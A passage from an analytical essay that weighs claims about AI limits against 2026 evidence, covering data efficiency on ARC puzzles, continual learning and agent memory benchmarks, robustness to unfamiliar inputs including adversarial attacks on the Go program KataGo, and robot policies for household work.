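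Some evidence from networks trained from scratch suggests that part of deep learning's need for data comes from the training recipe and could shrink. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It scored 44%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the web. Faisal reports 35.69% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights. Such networks still have to train on puzzles of the same family, while people solve them without having seen one before.

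### Two claims that remain

The claim about training is now that no network trained only on as much experience as a child gets can learn new tasks as readily as the child. This claim still holds. A network trained on no more than 100 million words and a few years of video would refute it by matching the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3's private games, provided that its developers had not trained it on similar games.

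Astra has reached human-level efficiency on small, unseen games with no tailored scaffold, which was the obvious test for a trained model. The surviving claim is that no model improves at a long, complicated game as much as a new human player does from the same amount of play. The evidence for this claim is weaker than it was in July, and the claim could soon be overturned. A fair test would use at least five strategy games, so that one overpowered card can't decide the result. Nobody outside the games' studios would have played them, so there would be no guides to memorise. Twenty volunteers would play each game for 50 hours. The model would get as many attempts as the median volunteer completed, with a general-purpose scaffold that its developer fixed before seeing the games. The claim would be overturned if the model matched the median volunteer on four of the five games and its later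 attempts improved on its first by at least as much as the volunteers' did.

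## Learning on the job and keeping what was learned

A good employee is better at a job in the sixth month than in the first. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that language models can't improve this way: "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." Patel, a podcast host, had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but the models did not improve.

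Patel compared using a model to teaching saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions. He granted that models learn within a session. After he had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were good, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned about his style.

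The sentence about being stuck is now false if taken literally, because agents that keep notes improve over a series of related tasks. The claim has narrowed to a comparison with new employees, who keep improving at one job for months. Nobody has shown an AI system that does the same.

### Why developers don't simply keep training

Training a model a little more after each day's work could help it keep what it learned, but training on a new task can destroy its ability to do an old one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that researchers have known of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

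Even a network with two weights can forget an old task when it learns a new one. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 0. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 1. Training on it moves only $w_1$, because $x_2$ is 0, and ends with the weights at (1, 0). Task B has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 3. The network outputs 1, so training raises both weights equally until they reach (2, 1). The network now gets B right, but it outputs 2 on task A instead of 1. The weights (1, 2) would solve both tasks, but training on B alone did nothing to favour them over other weights that solve B.

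Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered to the old task:

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(w_i - w_i^A\big)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $w_i^A$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to weight $i$. It is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the answer with respect to that weight. In the example, $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$, because task A never uses the second weight. The penalty therefore holds $w_1$ at 1 but lets $w_2$ rise to 2, and the network solves both tasks.

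The method works less well when both tasks depend on the same weights. If task A's input had been (1, 1), the penalty would have resisted changes to either weight, and the result would have been a compromise between the two tasks. Raising $\lambda$ then protects the old task at the expense of the new one. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old training data in with the new. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a recipe of this kind that let models of up to ten billion weights learn new text with almost no loss on the old. A developer with the old data and plenty of computing power can therefore manage forgetting, but it is harder to prevent when the new data are one user's corrections from one afternoon.

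Some networks also become worse at learning itself. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. Scienceline's *AI can't learn forever* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from around 85% at first to around 60% by the 5,000th task. Each score is for the task the network has just practised, so the decline is a loss of plasticity rather than forgetting of earlier tasks. Dohare said his team was unsure of the causes, but they proposed resetting the network's least useful units to their starting state. Clare Lyle of Google DeepMind told Scienceline it was an open question whether this would work in larger models.

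### Notes in place of new weights

Commercial developers mostly avoid both problems by freezing the weights at release and letting the scaffold change instead. After a task, the agent writes down what it found out, and the scaffold adds some of that text to the model's input the next time. The text may be facts about a project, lessons from a failure, or a skill, which is a file of instructions for one kind of task.

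This method carries over whatever people or models can put into words or code, and it works best for procedures. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared paired runs and found that 65.7% of cases involved a skill that steadied the agent's procedure, while only 4.5% involved one that supplied missing knowledge. An agent that once worked out the right order for a set of steps can follow it again. Patel's editors had mostly learned a sense of why one clip is funnier than another, which is much harder to write down.

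Careful note-keeping can greatly improve agents' performance. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, gave agents 20 series of related, increasingly difficult tasks, 166 in all. After every task, their system compared what the agent had done with the results of automatic checks. It kept only lessons that the evidence supported and withdrew those that later evidence contradicted. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.7% of the tasks with this system and 44.0% without it. The advantage over agents without notes appeared from the second task of a series onwards, as expected if it comes from experience. But the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, fell from 37.3% to 28.9% with the system.

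Repeated rewriting can ruin a language model's notes even when they are based on correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 ARC-style puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. With those lessons in its input, the model's accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell to about 54%. When it wrote the lessons in one pass from all the solutions, accuracy stayed at 100%. During the repeated revisions, the model had grouped puzzles that needed different rules and dropped the conditions under which a rule applied.

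A stronger model delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes. With full control of its own notes, it peaked at 80% and had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the raw records of past attempts worked about as well as most methods of distilling them into lessons.

Agents that store what they learn in notes can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, even though their weights don't change. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of requests that left out something necessary, so the agents needed to ask for it. The next series of requests was complete, and agents were penalized for needless questions. One method, which rewrites the agent's standing instructions, gained 15.5 points on the first kind of request, then lost 13.0 of them while adapting to the second. Over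 four such sequences, the three methods they tested ended only 1.4 to 3.7 points above where they had started. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents that had adapted their scaffolds to one set of coding tasks could solve almost none of the tasks in an earlier set.

Testing each change against old work reduces forgetting. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept a sample of past cases and rejected any edit to the scaffold that made the agent fail a case it used to get right. On simulated household tasks, average forgetting was 2.64% with this check and 10.94% without it, while final success rates were nearly the same, at about 62% and 63%. The check limits forgetting when the notes change, much as the penalty in elastic weight consolidation does when the weights change.

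Well-meant instructions from other people can also make an agent perform worse. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 307 cases in which a skill made Claude Opus 4.6 do worse than it did with no skill or a different one. These skills were curated or publicly shared, not learned by the agent. In 125 cases the agent failed the task, usually because a skill that looked relevant led it to get a required element wrong or leave it out. In the other 182 it succeeded but used more than twice as many tokens or took more than twice as long, often because it treated a list of optional checks as compulsory. Dong and colleagues searched for these cases, so their count doesn't show how common they are. In an earlier benchmark that they cite, skills helped on average but lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

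### Four tests of learning from experience

A model may score well on a long series of tasks only because it was good to begin with. To isolate learning, testers can run the same system twice, once with its memory intact and once with the memory wiped before every task. Four benchmarks published in 2026 test whether agents improve with experience, and three of them make this comparison. The four are *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June); Continual Learning Exam (October); Continual AutoResearch, which Qin, Deng and colleagues describe in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November); and Continual-ARC (Lenton and colleagues, November).

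| Test | What the agent does | Gain from experience | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Six kinds of work, each a series of related problems | At most 25.4% of the possible improvement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input |
| Continual Learning Exam | 120 ladders of five professional assignments | Not isolated; feedback and a second try add 5.3 points (median) | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code: 47.7% of levels |
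| Continual AutoResearch | Nine families of machine-learning problems, 30 minutes each | Speed of search: +3.0 to +21.3 points; final result: −0.9 to +7.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 80 out of 100, with or without memory |
| Continual-ARC | 200 puzzles of 25 recurring kinds, then a test on new kinds | On new kinds: little or nothing from notes, 29% of the cost from training weights | On new kinds, Qwen3.5-9B with trained weights |

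None of the four includes human scores in its main results, although the original claim compares models with employees. Epoch AI's board game, on which models didn't improve over 30 plays in July, is still one of the few tests of learning through practice that also has human scores.

Asawa and colleagues built their problems around facts that no model could know in advance. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with disguised table names and odd formats, using as few queries as it can. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The measure of learning is

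$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

where each $r$ is an average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible one. A system that scores 40 out of 100 with its memory wiped and 55 with it intact has a gain of 25%. The best result came from the simplest method, which is to keep everything in the model's input. A purpose-built memory system called ACE, running on GPT-5.4, cost twice as much per run and gained only 8.6%. Agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. In a series about medical studies, no system learned anything much, although experts had judged that the problems contained a pattern to find.

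Continual Learning Exam is the closest to office work. In one ladder, an agent maintains a processor design by deciding which published bug fixes matter, diagnosing a faulty counter, adapting a fix, preparing a security review and finally writing a list of known faults for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and the best system finished only 28 of the 120 ladders, partly because the grading is strict. A level has about 27 criteria on average, and an agent that met each one 98% of the time, independently, would still pass only 58% of levels. The benchmark lacks a run with the memory wiped, so the 5.3 points measure the combined effect of feedback and another attempt. The results are good evidence that agents struggle with long chains of professional work, but weak evidence about whether they learn from it.

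In Continual AutoResearch, experience made agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory led copies with wiped memory by an average of 24.0 points. At the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points. Most of the early advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner, for example by reusing code. Qin and colleagues also gave agents summary cards from earlier problems. For two of the models, cards from an unrelated series did about as much for the final result as relevant ones.

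Continual-ARC penalises an agent one unit for each wrong answer and each worked example it asks for, and 16 units for an unsolved puzzle. The same kinds of puzzle return after a break with new grids, so memorised answers don't help, but an agent that remembers the rule should solve them with almost no penalty. Without special guidance, most agents showed no measurable reduction in penalties. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but its scaffold showed it only six notes at a time, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of 154 returns. Once the researchers told it to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it and reuse it, GLM reduced its penalty by 74% on kinds it had met before. On new kinds, the reduction was still within the range of chance.

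### Weights that change in use

Lenton and colleagues also trained a model's weights during the series, with very different results. Between rounds, they adjusted a small set of weights added to the nine-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-9B so that it imitated how the stronger GLM would have played in the same positions. It then solved 47 to 52 of 100 puzzles of kinds it had not been trained on, up from 18 before training. Part of the gain came from learning to use the scaffold, since the untrained model solved 31 without one. The rest seems to be improved skill at the puzzles. Training on two users' puzzles at once raised the saving on new kinds of puzzle from 29% to 40%.

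This result is the best evidence here that weight updates can carry a general skill from one task to the next where notes can't. But the student had a stronger teacher whose reasoning it could copy, and the teacher had expert instructions. The team's attempts without a teacher failed. A leading model has no stronger model to imitate, so the result doesn't yet show how such a model could learn from its own work.

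Test-time training needs no teacher because it uses the input itself as training data. For example, a model might adjust some of its weights as it reads a document by training to predict the next word. Several of the strongest systems on the first set of ARC puzzles adapted their weights to the puzzles they had to solve, but they then discarded the changes and so learned nothing lasting.

By December 2026, no major laboratory appears to have released a general assistant whose weights change as it works for a user. According to Continual Learning Exam, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork rely on preset procedures for memory and skills. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say that retraining after every session would be far too expensive and that training on a few recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities. Privacy is another problem, since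 what a model learns from one customer could reach others through shared weights. A laboratory would also have to keep repeating its safety tests as the weights changed. Patel expected laboratories to release a broken early version of on-the-job learning well before one that works.

### Long contexts and frequent new models

One reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights if it can reread everything that has happened, and that a better model will replace it in a few months anyway.

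Good evidence supports the first half of the reply. Keeping the full history did best on Continual Learning Bench, and raw records held up well against distilled lessons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which is only ten working days of nonstop talk but three years of an employer's corrections at a thousand words a day. However, an agent's own work fills the window quickly, and the scaffold then has to summarise the contents. Patel described Claude Code undoing an improvement that he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He thought summaries would be even more brittle outside software, where less of the work consists of text.

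Frequent retraining makes up for a lack of general skill. In Continual AutoResearch, experience did little to improve the strongest models' final results, probably because they already did well from the start. Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Dohare pointed out, but one run serves every customer. A new model still won't know what a particular client disliked last month. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, which depend on such local facts, Claude Opus 4.7 learned less than the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6. The case for relying on retraining is therefore convincing for short jobs and for skills that many employers need, but much less so for a long job that is hard because it requires knowing one employer's business.

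### Six months with one employer

Patel's own test would be to hire an AI video editor and see whether, after six months, it understood his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job this well in any white-collar work.

A test with one editor and one podcast would leave too much to chance, so a fair version needs about ten employers in different fields. Each would take on a newcomer and an AI system in the same week, and give both the same assignments and feedback for six months. Nobody would be allowed to edit the system's notes by hand or tune it to the job. A second copy of the system would do the same assignments with its memory wiped every morning, to separate what the system learned from the ability it started with. Once a month, the newcomers and the AI systems would repeat a type of task from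 the first weeks, to check for forgetting.

Judges would grade the work from the first and last months without knowing who had produced it. An AI system that starts out better than the newcomer has less room to improve, so the comparison should measure gains as a share of the improvement possible, as Continual Learning Bench does. The claim would be overturned if, in at least eight of the ten jobs, the system's lead over its wiped copy in the last month was as large by this measure as the newcomer's improvement since the first month, and the system did not get worse at the repeated tasks. It would not matter whether the system stored its lessons in weights or in files.

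## Performance on inputs unlike the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle cases between their training examples but fail on cases outside them. This still holds for two kinds of case. Models do far worse than people on some unfamiliar visual tasks, and in Go, an opponent who looked for weak spots could beat programs stronger than any human, even after their developers had trained them to resist such attacks. As a general claim it is now too broad, because models keep nearly all their accuracy on many altered or newly written problems.

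### A gap that needs a human control

Suppose a model $f$ learns from examples drawn from a distribution $P$, meaning a source that makes some inputs common and others rare, and then meets examples from a different distribution $Q$. This is distribution shift, and its usual measure is the loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta = \text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_Q(f)$$

A program trained on daytime road photographs might find 95% of the pedestrians in new daytime photographs and 70% in night photographs, a gap of 25 points. Night photographs are harder for people too. If people drop 9 points, from 99% to 90%, only the other 16 points of the gap are a weakness of the program.

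The definition is harder to apply to language models, because $P$ is much of the web and developers don't publish exactly what they used. Nearly every paragraph a user types is new, but it is usually similar in kind to text in the training data. For example, it is unclear whether a mathematics contest held last week is out-of-distribution, because its problems are new but the web holds thousands like them. A critic who calls every failure out-of-distribution and every success in-distribution makes the claim impossible to refute. Testers can avoid this by altering problems that models already solve, or by studying a system whose training data they know completely.

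### Small changes to pictures

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. To see how they work, suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Shifting every number by 0.01 hardly changes the picture, but an attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each shift so that the total rises by about 1.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.004.

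Adversarial examples measure a classifier's worst-case performance, which can be very poor even when its average performance is excellent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best classifiers score close to 100% on ordinary pictures. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record on adversarially altered pictures to about 74%. They estimated that people would level off near 90%, because some alterations change what the picture shows. That leaves the best classifier about 16 points behind people after more than a decade of work.

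### Jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks could combine familiar words in new ways, as a person who learns the verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Their test, SCAN, pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. They divided the data in three ways, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes. The networks were almost perfect when the data was divided randomly. The networks did very poorly when the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, and when training showed "jump" only on its own but the test included "jump twice".

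The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time, and transformers have since largely replaced them. The result was also disputed at the time. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a network design that did substantially better.

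The SCAN benchmark has been solved. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported that a version of GPT-3 got at least 99% right on every split of the data after seeing 14 worked examples. Their prompt had the model break each command into parts and solve them in order. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached only 16%. The model could recombine known pieces, but it needed people to show it that it should do so.

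### Smaller kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned questions from a popular set of school arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same question and generally fell when the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't cut accuracy much more, by as much as 65%. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

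Those models are several generations old. *VeRA* (2026) repeats the idea with 16 newer models and harder mathematics, using new variants of existing problems. On variants of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points, and every model did worse. Results on the other sets make this look less like the old weakness. Accuracy fell about half as much on problems from a more recent year of the contest. It fell only about one point on a control set that is also hard but has circulated less, and on another set it didn't fall at all.

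The best explanation is that the models had seen the 2024 contest problems, or discussions of them, in training, which made their scores on the originals too high. The variants then measure roughly what the models can do. The lower scores on the variants are poor evidence that models fail on unfamiliar problems, because scores on the control problems barely fell after the same rewriting.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning still affects model performance a little. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that such changes could lower average performance by up to about 21%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models tested, lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, from typing errors alone. *Brittlebench* presents this as evidence against the idea that scaling up models solves the problem, because the leading models had the same kind of sensitivity as small ones.

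*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Different alterations to the input, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had small and largely interchangeable effects, like random noise. On tasks they did well, models gave more stable answers than their accuracy alone would produce by chance. If that is right, models become more stable as they get better at a task, and stability doesn't have to be solved separately. The two findings are compatible if better models are still sensitive in the same way, but less so. Either way, typing errors are a weak test of unfamiliar input, because they are common on the web.

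### Impossible ferries

*The Illusion of Thinking* extended the dispute to reasoning models. Output length limits can't explain the models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because their first wrong move came early and the Apple researchers left out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* makes a better objection: counting moves is a bad way to measure how hard a problem is. Hanoi has a long solution, but each move follows from a simple rule, without any search. A planning puzzle with a much shorter solution can require weighing many options at every step. A model might therefore get through a hundred Hanoi moves and fail a puzzle that needs ten.

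*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-ran two of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The original experiment included versions with no solution and marked the models wrong for not solving them. On solvable versions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The Hanoi result was more robust. Models still had trouble at around eight disks even when asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length was not the whole explanation.

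These models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published results of the same move-listing test on models from late 2026. The remaining claim has little to do with unfamiliar inputs, since the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles on the web.

### A ring of stones

Go is the cleaner test because the training distribution is known, as top Go programs learn almost entirely from games against themselves. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second network solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

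The attacker first won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and ran the attack again.

The new attacker instead gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

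People can use the same trick without a computer. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero, another program, when it examined 100,000 positions per move. People do far worse against these programs in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) says that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, and that few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match even with the head start.

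Training KataGo on positions like those used in the attacks did not remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, one of which KataGo's developer had already tried. From December 2022 he started a small fraction of the training games from positions containing rings, and KataGo became good at beating the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It won 27% when KataGo examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, their plain-language summary. Another attacker found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games at a lower search setting. The developer added both kinds of position to the training, but a new attacker still won 56% of games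 against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move.

For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The final version beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move and 4% when it examined 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even when the defender examined 65,536.

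Researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new version played at the level of top professionals but still lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it, so the weakness doesn't come from the convolutional design alone. Self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that trains only against opponents of its own strength may rarely see such rings of stones.

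This is a matter of distribution because people and programs handle the variations so differently. Rings differ in size, in what is inside them and in how many empty points touch them, and there are very many combinations. Tseng and colleagues write that the differences are subtle to people and make defending no harder for them. A novice who understands one ring understands them all, but the network had to learn them nearly one variety at a time. The result does not prove that the weakness is permanent. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work.

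In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, cutting the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% across 24 recorded games. That is a fixed set of games, though, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that programs can learn to handle old attacks and still lose to new ones. In the summer of 2026, KataGo's training run switched to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient. Nobody appears to have published a new attack on these networks. Since the earlier transformer also lost, the switch by itself is no reason to think the weakness is gone.

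### New tasks in 2026

Like narrow Go programs, general models can have trouble with unfamiliar situations, even ones nobody designed to trick them. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models on two benchmarks, giving them the same tasks both normally and with a single change to the agent's interaction. Each model made 300 altered runs on each benchmark. The paper reports the drop as a percentage of the original score, so an agent that falls from 60% to 45% has lost 25%. Every model lost performance on both benchmarks. Models with identical scores on the normal tasks could lose very different amounts, so a high score on those tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will cope with a change.

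Results from July in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) show a much larger gap between models and people. Its 85 problems require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to count the separate connected shapes in a tangled drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. GPT-5.5 still scored 2.4% without the pictures, so seeing them helped it solve about seven more problems. Newer models have since replaced all six and may score higher.

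| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs (2024) | From nearly 100% to about 74%, for the best classifier | Level off near 90% |
| Fresh variants of 2024 contest problems, *VeRA* | Down 14.2 points on average | – |
| Fresh variants of the control problems, *VeRA* | Down about 1 point | – |
| Typing errors in MMLU, *Brittlebench* | Down about 2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| Repeated looking, *An Exam for Active Observers* | 10.6% for the best model | 96.1% |

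Where the human score is blank, we can't tell how much of a drop comes from harder questions. A low score can also come from a faulty test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade six physics benchmarks, and faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the errors they examined. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right answer at least once in four tries more than 90% of the time. That measure is generous, since a model that got each problem right half the time would score 94%. The visual exam is less likely to be faulty, because three people averaged 96% on it, which would be very unlikely with a wrong answer key. But it doesn't separate unfamiliarity from poor visual perception. A model that can't follow a line through a drawing would fail even if it had trained on a million such drawings.

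### Proofs that nobody had written

AI has proved or disproved conjectures that had been open for decades, including the unit distance conjecture, and no training set contained the answers. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks only fill gaps between known examples. Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so the AI proofs still count as evidence if they do the same. "Generalization without Systematicity", the paper that introduced the SCAN benchmark, claimed that networks couldn't recombine known pieces in this way.

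A better reply is that a model can be very unreliable on unfamiliar mathematics problems and still solve some of them, because it can try thousands of times and use a proof checker to find a correct attempt. This limits what we can conclude from the proofs, but it doesn't mean they were luck. Random text would almost never form a correct proof of many pages, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success requires a great deal of skill far from any worked example. The proofs refute the claim that models can't go beyond their training data, but they don't show how often models are right on unfamiliar problems when nobody can check the answer, as in the first hour of an agent's work on an unusual request.

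### Equal losses and a beaten attacker

A test that could overturn what remains has to compare how much accuracy models and people lose when they move from ordinary tasks to unfamiliar ones. After a model's release, specialists in ten fields, several of them visual, could each write 200 ordinary tasks and 200 unfamiliar counterparts and keep them all private. Models and skilled people would then do both sets. The test would refute the first claim if the model's loss of accuracy was within three points of the people's overall and within ten points in every field. A model that scored far below the people on the ordinary tasks would have to catch up first, because a score near zero has no room to drop.

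Researchers could test the claim in Go by repeating the existing attack on KataGo's newest network at superhuman settings, with the attacker allowed 14% of the computation used to train the network. The claim would be overturned for Go if several independently trained attackers each won fewer than 5% of their games, and if strong players who had studied the ring trick could no longer win with it.

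## Physical work in unfamiliar places

In 2022 Gary Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 would still be unable to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". The prediction builds on Steve Wozniak's idea of asking a robot to make coffee in a house it doesn't know. It was one of five in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, in which Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. His forecast that household humanoids would remain mostly demonstrations in 2026 is a milder version of the same claim.

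Both claims still hold. In the largest home test of 2026, robots completed simple chores in unfamiliar homes 56% of the time, and nobody appears to have shown a robot cooking a whole meal in a kitchen it had never seen. The broader claim that AI can't work safely in the physical world has narrowed, because driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

### Scarce data and broken glasses

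Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move, so robot companies have to create one. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. Its data set of human behaviour, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技. At that rate, Index takes under 12 minutes to gain 400 hours, as much as all the household recordings from mobile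 robots behind π0.5, a leading robot model of 2025. However, film of a person's hands doesn't record the joint positions or forces that a robot needs, so an hour of it isn't equal to an hour of robot recordings.

Handling objects also leaves less room for error than moving around them. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Simulators are less reliable for gripping than for navigation, so skills practised in them carry over less well to the real world. A coding agent can restore the last working version of a program, but a robot can't undo some of its mistakes, such as breaking a glass or burning onions.

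Trials on real robots are also slow. METR can run a thousand software attempts on copies of a model at once, but each physical attempt takes up a robot and a room. To show with the usual statistical confidence that a robot with a 95% success rate beats one with 90%, researchers need about 435 trials of each. At five minutes a trial, that is 36 hours per robot, not counting the time to reset the room between trials.

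### From camera images to movements

In robotics, a policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements. Many leading policies are vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text from the web and then learn to output movements as well. *π0.5* (2025) describes in detail one such model from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up.

The model takes in a goal $g$, such as "put away the dishes", and an observation $o$, which consists of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It first writes the next step $s$ in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movements $a$:

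$$\pi(a, s \mid o, g) = \pi(a \mid o, s)\,\pi(s \mid o, g)$$

The goal affects the robot's movements only through the step it picks, so a robot that picks a bad step will still carry it out. Each movement is a list of 18 or 19 target values for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, and the robot gets a new list 50 times a second.

The model learns to turn random noise into one plausible movement, because it can't rely on the average of the movements that people have demonstrated. If half of the people reach around the left side of a mug and half around the right, the average movement knocks it over. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated movement $a$ with noise $\omega$ to get $\tau a + (1-\tau)\omega$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict $\omega - a$ from the mixture. If $a$ is 0.6 and $\omega$ is −0.2, the model should predict −0.8, and subtracting that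 from the noise gives back 0.6. In use, the model starts from pure noise and makes the correction in ten small steps.

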